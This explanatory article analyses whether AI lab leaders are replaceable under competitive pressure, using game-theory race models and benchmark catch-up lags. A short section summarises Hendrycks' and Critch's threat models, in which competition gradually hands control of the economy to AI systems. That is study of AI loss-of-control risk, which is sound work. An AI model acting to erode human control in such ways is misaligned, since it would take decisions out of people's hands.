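# Replaceability of AI lab leaders under competitive pressure

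## What does "if we don't, someone else will" claim about AI leaders?

People who run artificial intelligence (AI) companies often say "if we don't, someone else will" to justify continuing work they themselves call dangerous. Their reasoning is that if one company slowed down or stopped, a rival at home or abroad would soon build much the same thing, so the first company's restraint would achieve nothing. If that is right, it also matters little who runs an AI company or what that person decides, because much the same technology would arrive whoever was in charge.

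The claim concerns frontier labs, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Berkowitz (2026) counted four big ones in September 2026 in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, Sam Altman runs OpenAI, and Elon Musk runs SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. At Google DeepMind, co-founder Demis Hassabis became chairman in August 2026 and Koray Kavukcuoglu now manages the lab day to day, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* (2026). Kavukcuoglu reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Meta, under Mark Zuckerberg, competes with all four. Zuckerberg, Musk, Amodei and Pichai were among the executives who met President Trump in late September, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026). Six firms signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino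 (2026) described the accord as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

People call AI development a race because of the money and because of China. Roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, and American labs and officials fear that slowing down alone would hand the lead to Chinese developers. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warned that commercial pressure could produce a race to the bottom, in which each lab cuts safety because the others do. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a 2026 petition, "Pacing the Frontier", that describes every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The newsletter thezvi reprinted the text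 in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Industry insiders who spoke with Mills (2026) in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* went further and doubted that anyone could reconcile the race with safety.

### The premises, and Amodei's version of them

Spelled out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Others are able to build what this lab is building.
2. They are willing to build it.
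3. They would do so soon.
4. They would do so no more safely.
5. Therefore one leader's restraint changes nothing, or makes things worse.

Critics tend to challenge one premise at a time. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) wrote that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulation rewards some uses of a technology and punishes others. This challenges the second premise. Rivals are willing to build because they expect to gain from it, and a law can change what they gain. Former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky responded more bluntly to the lab chiefs who signed the petition, writing, "They could just stop" (quoted in The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). That may be true, but all four premises are about what the other labs would do next, which Sinofsky's remark doesn't address.

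The fullest recent statement of this claim by a lab leader is in Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. The essay is mostly a catalogue of the dangers of "powerful AI", by which Amodei means systems smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running in millions of copies. Near the end, Amodei calls the idea of stopping its development, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable", because the recipe is so simple that powerful AI emerges almost on its own from enough data and computing power. Amodei writes, "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast."

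Amodei's wording is narrower than the slogan. It covers the first three premises but not the fourth, since he does not add at that point that the other companies would be more careless. He also writes "nearly", which allows for a lag before a follower matches the leader, but he gives no figure for it. A lag of a few weeks or a year and a half would fit his sentence, and the consequences would be very different.

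The fourth premise, that the replacement would be worse, enters when Amodei moves from companies to countries. He argues that if every company in the democracies stopped, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", and he sees no way to persuade them to stop. He fears that they would use the technology to subjugate others. His claim about rival companies is more modest, that they would get there almost as quickly.

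Amodei's remedy casts some doubt on the first premise. The essay recommends denying autocracies chips and the machines that make them, giving democracies a buffer of a few years that they can use to build more carefully. Laws and industry standards would then manage the race among companies inside the democracies. But if withholding chips can delay a rival by years, the recipe's simplicity does not mean everyone can follow it, and policy partly determines who can. thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, gave this part of the essay little weight and took Amodei to be affirming a commitment to racing and ruling out most of what might be done about it.

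### Replaceability as a subtraction

To say that a leader is replaceable is to make a claim about a counterfactual, that is, about what would have happened had someone else been in charge. It can be written as a subtraction:

*expected outcome with this leader − expected outcome with the likely replacement*

"Expected" means an average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Where several people or labs might step in, the second term averages over them too. The closer the result is to zero, the more replaceable the leader. The leader should be compared with the likely replacement, rather than with an ideal leader or no leader at all. Many claims that a founder is indispensable mistakenly compare the founder with no leader.

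"Outcome" is too coarse a word, though, because a leader might change at least four things: whether powerful AI gets built, when, how safely, and who controls it. Replacing the leader can make no difference to one of these and a large difference to another.

In an invented case, Lab A is ahead, and its chief executive insists on three months of testing before any release. Lab B is some months behind and tests for two weeks. Lab A's deputy, who would take over if the chief executive left, thinks one month of testing is enough.

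| | The chief executive stays | Lab A stops and Lab B fills its place | The deputy takes over Lab A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it built? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| When? | Month 12 | Month 18 | Month 10 |
| Chance of a serious accident | 2% | 6% | 4% |
| Who controls it? | Lab A's chief executive | Lab B's chief executive | The former deputy |

Lab A's chief executive is perfectly replaceable when it comes to whether the system is built, since that entry is the same in every column. On safety, the chief executive lowers accident risk by four percentage points compared with Lab B and by two compared with the deputy. The chief executive also speeds the technology up by six months compared with Lab B but slows it down by two months compared with the deputy, so whether someone is hastening AI or holding it back can depend entirely on which replacement they are compared with.

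Amodei drew a similar line in November 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* moves from whether to build AI to how to build it, and argues that when many developers are capable of building it, "the 'how' matters enormously". Safeguards against misuse depend on the developer, and so does the willingness to hold back a model that looks wrong. Amodei also describes Anthropic's founding aim as making AI across the industry less dangerous than it would have been without Anthropic, which applies the subtraction above to a whole company. This account comes from the head of that company and describes a hope more than a measurement. Still, it shows that Amodei, who wrote the January sentence, does not take it to mean that a lab leader's choices make no difference.

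Timing matters more than the slogan suggests, because the value of a delay depends on what people can do with it. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling strong ones, but that by 2026 an extra year or two of work on current models could "greatly reduce" the risk of something going seriously wrong. He meant a coordinated slowdown, not one lab stepping aside. But if time has become that valuable, the short delay implied by "nearly as fast" is also worth something, provided the remaining labs use it for safety work.

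### Replacing a person and replacing a lab

The table has two replacement columns because the slogan combines two questions: what happens to a lab when a different person runs it, and what happens to the industry when a different lab does the work.

A successor inside a lab inherits its staff, chips, half-trained models and owners, so the work will probably continue at about the same speed. The effect on safety is harder to predict because it depends largely on what the board or owner wanted from the change. A leader who loses the job for being too slow will probably not have a slower successor. A rival lab that takes over the lead, by contrast, brings its own people and habits, and must first catch up.

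Google DeepMind is an example of the first kind of replacement, though it supports only limited conclusions. According to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026), the lab was under pressure in the summer of 2026 because its Gemini 3.5 Pro model was months late and several senior researchers had gone to competitors. Hassabis then gave up the post of chief executive. Dan Shipper, who runs an AI subscription business, said Hassabis cared more about long-term research directions than about the coding ability Google needed to compete. Kavukcuoglu had been more closely involved in recent model releases, and Pichai told staff that "we have to accelerate all this work". On this reading, Hassabis was replaced because his priorities no longer suited the competition Google faced. However, Google did not link the change to the delays, and all three men put out cheerful memos about it. The episode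 shows that a frontier lab can change its head, even a Nobel laureate who helped found it, and carry on. It does not show what would have happened to the industry if Google DeepMind had shut down.

Amodei's January sentence is only about companies, so someone could accept it fully and still think it matters a great deal who runs Anthropic.

### Restraint that achieves nothing, and restraint that does harm

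The argument's conclusion also has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that restraint achieves nothing. Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later came to fear them, used it when looking back at his life's work. The strong version is that restraint does harm, because it leaves the lead to someone more careless. Altman's 2015 email to Musk proposing what became OpenAI suggested this version, since Altman worried that Google would otherwise develop advanced AI first.

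The weak conclusion removes an objection to building AI but gives no reason to build it. If the outcome is the same whether or not a lab builds, the world loses nothing when the lab stops. The reason to build has to come from elsewhere, such as profit or the strong conclusion. Amodei's September essay argues that not building would either deprive humanity of AI's benefits or put AI in the hands of authoritarian powers. If others would build it nearly as fast, the benefits would arrive nearly as fast too, and the argument would rest almost entirely on the concern about authoritarian powers.

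The strong conclusion does supply a reason, but a demanding one, because it requires the careful lab to stay in front. It also needs a stricter fourth premise than "no more safely". The replacement has to be worse by enough to outweigh the value of the delay. In the invented case, Lab A's withdrawal triples the chance of an accident, so the strong conclusion may well hold. If Lab B's risk were 2%, the same as Lab A's, only the weak conclusion would hold, and withdrawing would still bring six months' delay. If Lab B's risk were 1%, Lab A ought to stop. The table also assumes that Lab B would behave the same way with or without a competitor. If Lab B tests for only two weeks because Lab A is ahead of it, Lab A's exit might lead it to test for longer.

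Lab leaders seem to believe the stricter premise about each other. VandeHei (2026), in *How to think about the AI gods*, a digest of the journalist Kevin Roose's reporting, portrays Amodei as believing that he is building the equivalent of the atomic bomb and "must get there before the reckless do", and adds that it is unclear whether the reckless are the Chinese or Altman. Cowen (2026), in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, draws on Roose's book and finds that Amodei, Altman and Musk each think the others unfit to hold very powerful AI. Cowen takes them to be sincere. Even so, each can reason that his own restraint would do harm, so all three race, although at most one can be the most careful. None of them is well placed to judge who that is, because each has a company at stake. Cowen would prefer that they all finish roughly level.

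The same reasoning about China has more official backing. In September 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said of a pause, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. David Sacks, a former Trump official, made the same objection to the lab leaders' calls for a slower pace that month, according to Berkowitz. Amodei accepts a version of it in which the democracies can slow down by as much as their lead over China, but a larger slowdown would put Chinese projects in front. This changes the strong conclusion from a case against restraint in general to a limit on how much restraint is safe.

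## Why might competition leave a lab leader little choice?

In Cowen's account, Amodei, Altman and Musk race because each distrusts the others, so the race can happen even if none of them is reckless. The prisoner's dilemma is a standard explanation of how sensible people get into this position. It comes from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

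### From prisoner's dilemma to stag hunt

Suppose two labs each decide, once, whether to build powerful AI or hold off. Building lowers a lab's own payoff by 1 unit. A lab that builds alone also takes 10 units from the other, in customers, influence or control. If both build, neither takes anything from the other, and each is 1 unit worse off than if both had held off. Grace (2022) used these numbers in *Let’s think about slowing down AI* and stressed that she had made them up. Each cell shows Lab A's payoff, then Lab B's.

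| | Lab B holds off | Lab B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A holds off** | 0, 0 | −10, +9 |
| **Lab A builds** | +9, −10 | −1, −1 |

If Lab B holds off, Lab A gets 9 by building and 0 by holding off. If Lab B builds, Lab A loses 1 by building and 10 by holding off. Lab A does better by building whatever Lab B does, and Lab B can reason the same way, so both build and get −1 when they could have had 0. If only one leader decides to hold off, that lab loses 10 instead of 1, and the other lab still builds the AI.

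Now add a shared danger. In another of Grace's versions, if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe that costs both labs 10 units. If they escape it, the winnings change hands as before. The average payoffs become:

| | Lab B holds off | Lab B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A holds off** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| **Lab A builds** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

Lab A's best choice now depends on Lab B. If Lab B holds off, Lab A loses 1 unit by building and nothing by holding off. If Lab B builds, Lab A loses 6 by building too and 10 by holding off. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. In its two stable outcomes, either both labs build or both hold off. Both labs prefer the second, so each would build only if it doubted that the other would hold off.

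With Grace's numbers, if the chance of catastrophe is *p*, the payoff is 9 − 20*p* for building alone, −1 − 10*p* for building alongside a rival, and −10 for holding off while the rival builds. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when *p* is below 45% and a stag hunt when it is between 45% and 90%. Above 90%, building is a mistake whatever the rival does.

Those thresholds depend on invented stakes. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives a more general rule that leaves out the cost of building. If winning is a gain of *W* and catastrophe a loss of *D*, the race becomes a stag hunt when the chance of catastrophe reaches *W*/(*W* + *D*). If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 10%. According to the post, Amodei and Musk have both put the risk of an AI takeover at 10% or more. The formula doesn't include how bad it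 would be to lose the race, because it tests whether a lab would want to build when nobody else is building.

Lab leaders' remarks don't show whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he answered "I think so" (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said it was very hard to get an enforceable agreement. Players in a prisoner's dilemma would give the same answers, because they also prefer a joint pause to a joint race. But they would break the pause once the others had stopped, and nobody asked Hassabis or Amodei whether they would do that.

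### How much safety a lead can buy

Labs also choose how careful to be, which a table with two options leaves out. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and picks a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

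A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When every team knows the others' capabilities, the runner-up's options determine how much safety the leading team can choose without losing the race. Let Δ be the leading team's lead in capability and *s* the level of safety it chooses.

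- If the runner-up lets the leading team win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*), which is the chance that the AI works times what a rival's success is worth to it.
- If the runner-up wants to win, it has to make up the gap by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. It can then expect almost *s* − Δ.

The runner-up has no reason to cut corners as long as *s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leading team can therefore keep a safety level of at most Δ/*e*, its lead divided by its rival's enmity, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula but assume that every team has the same enmity.

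With an enmity of 0.8, a team that leads by 0.2 can choose a safety level of up to 0.25 without being overtaken, which means at least a 75% chance of disaster. A team that leads by 0.6 can choose up to 0.75. If the team with the smaller lead chose 0.5, the runner-up could win by lowering its own safety level to just under 0.3. It would do so, because winning would be worth almost 0.3 to it, compared with 0.1 for letting the leading team win.

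This supports the slogan up to a point, because the leading team's caution depends more on the size of its lead than on the character of whoever runs it. But enmity between teams also matters, and it depends on the people involved. If the runner-up's enmity fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the same lead of 0.2 would allow twice as much safety. A chief executive whom rivals trusted could therefore make the whole race safer without changing the lab's own research. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

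The model does not cover a leading team that refuses to cut corners even if that means losing, but the outcome follows from its assumptions. Suppose a team with a lead of 0.2 commits itself to complete safety. Its only rival can now win with a safety level just under 0.8, and has no reason to go lower. The careful team loses the race, but the chance of disaster is about 20% instead of 75%. This better outcome requires a leader who would accept losing rather than reduce safety, and that commitment is hard to keep. The careful team could retake the lead by reducing its safety very slightly, the rival would respond in the same way, and step by step they would return to a safety level of 0.25.

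A third team can reverse this result if it is 0.04 behind the runner-up and enmity is still 0.8. Once the leading team has in effect left the race, the other two compete with each other, and the runner-up can maintain a safety level of only 0.04/0.8, or 0.05. The chance of disaster rises to 95%. So in this model a front-runner's restraint can do a lot of good or a lot of harm, depending on how close together the teams behind it are.

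### More teams, more information, more risk

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out how the danger changes with the number of teams and with what they know. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 0.8, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, including its own | 38% | 75% |
| Its own capability only | 63% | 80% |
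| Every team's capability | 59% | 79% |

Extra teams usually make things worse, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more for winning than cutting corners does. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

Later models mostly agree about the effect of having more competitors. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Their model implies that splitting an industry into more firms moves resources from safety to speed. They also found that above a certain market size, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people in every area, even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

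In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tried to measure how much of the speed of AI development comes from competition. In the model, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule binding all three, they would take 69 months. At racing speed, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard of catastrophe by 0.083. Without a prize for finishing first, a lab would delay a month for a reduction of only 0.0075. Competition for first place explains the difference. However, Gan set the strength of that competition so that the simulated labs would race at the assumed speed, and took the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from another group's scenario. The month figures are therefore illustrative, and the comparison between one lab's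 restraint and a common rule is more useful.

Gan found that when one lab alone adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only partway, so one lab's restraint achieves something, but much less than a rule for everyone. Gan expects the accord that six companies signed in September 2026 to have no effect on the speed of the race, because it audits safety without limiting pace and each lab still gains as much from going faster. Labs would slow to the coordinated pace on their own if they all published every capability finding immediately, because none could get ahead and each lab's research would make every lab's models more dangerous, including its own. Actual open releases fall well short of this because they come late and leave things out.

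The models differ more on the effects of information. In Armstrong and colleagues' version, the race is safest when teams don't know their relative positions, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that rivals compete less if they learn they are far apart, but harder if they learn they are nearly level. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because the longer a firm can hide a new AI model, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival reacts.

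The disagreement is mainly about timing. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose a safety level once, so news about a rival can't help them cooperate. Fudenberg and Koh's two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment, so each can respond in kind when the other slows down or races. Labs make these decisions repeatedly, so the second model is closer to their situation. But in *Racing to Ruin*, which the same two economists published two months earlier, openness has a drawback, since faster detection can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

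*Cooperating against Catastrophe* also shows how the size of the risk decides which game the firms are playing. Safety research advances at a steady speed *g*, below the firms' top speed of 1. Danger arises whenever the most capable AI is ahead of safety. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β. Fudenberg and Koh sum up the danger in one number, the effective hazard, and find two cutoffs:

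- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a permanent joint slowdown, and racing is stable.
- From there up to (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both stable, as in a stag hunt.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is stable and all-out racing is not.

If α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. In an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, a firm slightly ahead slows down while its rival keeps racing, then speeds up again once the rival has caught up. The firm earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced throughout. This small loss makes racing the better choice against a rival that never slows, but pacing is better if the rival would slow down in return. The firm's leader therefore needs a good guess about how the rival's leader will respond more than unusual courage.

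Hostility between rivals also affects the one that is behind. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) studied states rather than companies and found that when rivals are only moderately hostile, the one behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. When hostility is high, it may use the technology while still behind.

In an experiment, people behaved partly as these models predict. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired volunteers and had them choose repeatedly between "Safe" development, which moved them one step forward, and "Unsafe" development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices paid more immediately but raised the player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Both of the researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players facing a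 maximum of 90% were no more careful than those facing 60%, and a player's general appetite for risk did not predict unsafe choices.

In an unplanned analysis of 338 players, players chose Unsafe more often after their opponent had just done so. Players who were behind also seemed to choose it more often, though the evidence for this was weaker. These results suggest that a leader's temperament may matter less than the lab's position. But players who chose Unsafe in the first round, before they had an opponent's move to react to, also tended to choose it later, so the choices still partly depended on the person. The setbacks also affected only the player who took the risk, and players might have chosen differently if they had faced a shared catastrophe.

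### Selection among firms

All these models start with a fixed set of players, but over several years competition can also change who the players are. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) takes three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, they pass on their characteristics, and some variants spread faster than others. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) applied these conditions mainly to AI systems, with competition among companies and militaries as the driving force. In his scenario, companies hand more and more decisions to AI because it is cheaper and faster, and those that resist "will simply be outcompeted".

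The conditions could hold for AI labs too. Labs differ in how careful they are, and a careful lab tends to stay careful because it hires people who prefer caution. Newcomers copy whichever labs are doing well. Whether caution makes a lab grow more slowly is an open question, but the policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), described one way it could. A lab earns back much of the enormous cost of training a frontier model in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. If that period lasts four months, a lab that spends an extra month on testing gives up a quarter of it.

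The loss then leads to further losses. Customers who wanted the best model that month have gone elsewhere, and some won't return. With less revenue, the lab has less to show investors and a smaller budget for its next training run. Researchers who want to work on the strongest models with the most computing power start considering offers from other labs. After a few rounds of this, the careful lab may still exist, but it is no longer at the frontier. The labs that remain there are all bold, although no one decided that they should be. Boards may filter individual chief executives in a similar way.

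Competition can also produce bold labs without eliminating any. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, describes processes that continue regardless of who performs each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. Different people lead along the way, and the group still arrives. He counts companies racing to the bottom on safety as such a process, because a company that keeps its standards falls behind.

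In a longer illustration, Critch describes companies that automate themselves until people can no longer control the economy. He retells the story several times, changing whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first and whether the banks adapt, but the ending stays the same because pressure to produce more keeps removing whoever is slowest. The retellings show that the idea is coherent, but Critch chose the ending, so they are not evidence that the real economy works this way.

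The selection argument is weaker for frontier labs than for bacteria. There are only about five such labs, and in such a small population luck can easily outweigh a modest disadvantage. Google can also pay for a slow year out of its other businesses. If caution attracts customers who need reliable systems, as it might, selection would favour careful labs. Critch notes that races to the top have happened in other industries. In his restaurant example, it can be easier to persuade the whole group to go somewhere else than to hold back one walker. Similarly, a chief executive who wants less racing might do more by pushing for rules that bind every lab than by dropping out alone.

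### Are the payoffs really those of an arms race?

Grace's main objection is that people assume, without checking, that the first of the two tables above describes the labs' situation. If AI is likely to destroy everyone, including its builders, a rival's willingness to build it is no reason to join in. She returned to the point in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), where she argues that the fact that people are racing doesn't show that racing is in their interest. In her example, several cities hurry to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, though nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers.

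She also doubts that economic pressure is as strong as people in the field suppose. Societies have slowed or avoided many valuable technologies out of caution, including human cloning, geoengineering and some vaccine research. Even when a rival is certain to race, racing back may be the wrong response. In one of her spreadsheet models, the rival invests only in capability, and half of a careful player's safety work also protects the rival's system. Investing fully in safety reduces the careful player's chance of finishing first from 50% to zero. With the other numbers she chose, doing so is still the best move, because making the likely winner half safe is better than having an even chance of winning unsafely.

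Others have reached similar conclusions about countries. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a country that speeds up adds to the competition it fears. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel and colleagues (2026) find conditions under which a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would serve each country's own interest. Their plain-language summary, *The Selfish Moratorium*, says that racing "is not always the dominant strategy".

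One common reply is that fear of losing overrides fear of the technology. An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, calls this the "suicide region", where both sides know AI is unsafe but are more afraid of the other side getting it first. In Grace's terms, this is the bad outcome of a stag hunt, and it can be very stable. With a 50% chance of catastrophe, her payoffs imply that a lab should hold off only if it is more than 80% sure the other lab will too. If losing to a rival lowered a lab's payoff by 20 units instead of 10, it would have to be more than 90% sure. *Racing to Ruin* similarly finds that every stable outcome ends in disaster when each firm thinks its rival may be the kind that never stops and trust is low enough.

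*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) formally models the suicide region. But it assumes two identical players and a fixed rate of learning about safety, so it leaves out most of the ways lab leaders could differ.

A better answer to Grace starts from those differences. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that even people trying to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. Suppose Lab A's leader puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% and Lab B's leader puts it at 20%. By Lab B's estimate, it gains 5 if it builds alone, loses 3 if both labs build, and loses 10 if only Lab A builds. Lab B will therefore build regardless of what Lab A does. Lab A's leader can work this out, and must then choose between losing 6 by building and losing 10 by holding off. Both labs build, even though Lab A's leader believes this carries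 a 50% chance of catastrophe.

Even if Grace is right about the danger, the race would still happen if just one leader thought the risk was low, or stood to gain enough personally to find it worth taking. Grace allows for that possibility in Time, where she writes that the payoffs for one player can differ from those for society as a whole.

This answer supports the claim that the labs would race more than the claim that their leaders are replaceable. If another optimist took over Lab A, nothing would change, because Lab A was going to build anyway. If someone who puts the risk at 50% took over Lab B, the two labs would be in a stag hunt, where each could hold off if it trusted the other to do the same.

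## If one lab stopped, how soon would another fill its place?

Public test scores can be used to estimate roughly how many months Amodei's "nearly as fast" might mean. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI found that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering. At that rate, a one-point rise takes a little under a month.

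### The gap at the top

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and two days later Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, gave it a score of 174. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Five points is roughly four months of progress. The trend pointed to about 168 for that week, so Fable 5.2 was also about five months ahead of the trend. But OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was about level with it within days, and the two models shared the top of the index when Hong compared them in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Since nobody can copy a frontier model in a week, OpenAI must have been building its model while Anthropic was still working on Fable 5.2.

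Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June. A month later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol with a list of benchmarks on which it beat Fable, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure*. Sol scored within 1.5 points of Fable on Epoch AI's index.

These gaps are close to the limits of what the index can measure. Epoch AI's 90% range for GPT-5.6 Sol runs from 158.7 to 164.4, a width equal to nearly five months of progress. Estimates also change over time. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee put GPT-6 Astra at 166, three points below its later score. Lee also found that the leader varied by subject, with GPT-6 Astra ahead in mathematics and Claude Fable 5.1 ahead in software engineering. Benchmark scores also don't establish how well a model does real work. When Hong gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, none met the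 standard the organisation sets for its employees.

### Taking one company out of the record

Another way to estimate the effect of losing a lab is to ignore its models and see when another company reached the same level. Thirteen models set a new record on the index between September 2024 and June 2026, and ten of them came from OpenAI. For each of those ten, the table lists the first model from another company that scored at least as high. The release dates and scores are those Epoch AI published in September 2026.

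| OpenAI's record | Released | First rival to match it | Months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.4 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 7.1 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 5.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 3.4 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.1 |
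| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 |

The average lag is 3.7 months. The longest was seven months, for o3, though xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of o3 in less than three months. Google set two of the other three records, and OpenAI beat them after 16 and 23 days. On this evidence, OpenAI's absence would have delayed the frontier by a few months, and Google's by a few weeks.

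Competitors used to take longer to catch up with the leading model. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and led for about a year, but Epoch AI found that no model since has led for much more than three months. A lab leader who said in 2023 that others would soon catch up was describing a wait about three times as long as is usual now.

However, the table probably understates the delay that OpenAI's absence would have caused, because rivals could study the models OpenAI released. Without o1, other labs might have taken longer to find out that training a model to reason at length was worth the expense.

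Release dates are also an imperfect record of what each lab can do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published charts of the company's progress that include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model is well above Fable 5.2, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the charts. OpenAI also has an unreleased model from November. If one of these companies stopped, the time until another lab had an equally capable model in-house could be shorter or longer than the gap between the labs' public releases, and outsiders can't tell which.

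In mid-August 2026 the best models from Google, SpaceXAI and Meta were further back, between five and just over seven points below Fable 5, or roughly five to six months behind. If Anthropic and OpenAI had both stopped then, another lab would have taken about half a year to catch up with Fable 5.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, show how closely a lab with less money can follow the leaders. Epoch AI put their average lag since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points. At the long-run trend, 8 points would take nearly seven months, so four may be an underestimate. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects more recent estimates of 6–7 months in cybersecurity and about 7 months in visual reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months in cybersecurity, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds*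 (2026).

People disagree partly because they measure different things. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) used a different index and found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months, with both scoring 51. But by then the best closed model scored 60. Chinese models, which include many of the strongest open-weight ones, have trailed American models by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI. That gap limits how far American labs could slow down and still stay ahead.

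### What losing one lab does to the wait

In a simple model, *n* labs are trying to reach a milestone, and each has the same constant rate of success, λ. The average wait until the first lab succeeds is 1/(*n*λ). If one lab drops out, the average wait becomes 1/((*n* − 1)λ), which is *n*/(*n* − 1) times as long.

With four labs and a rate of 0.25 a year, which gives each lab about a 22% chance of success within any one year, the average wait is 1 year. With three labs it is 1.33 years, so losing one lab costs four months. The cost depends heavily on how many labs there were:

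| Labs at the start | Average wait | Average wait with one fewer | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 months | 48 months | 24 months |
| 3 | 16 months | 24 months | 8 months |
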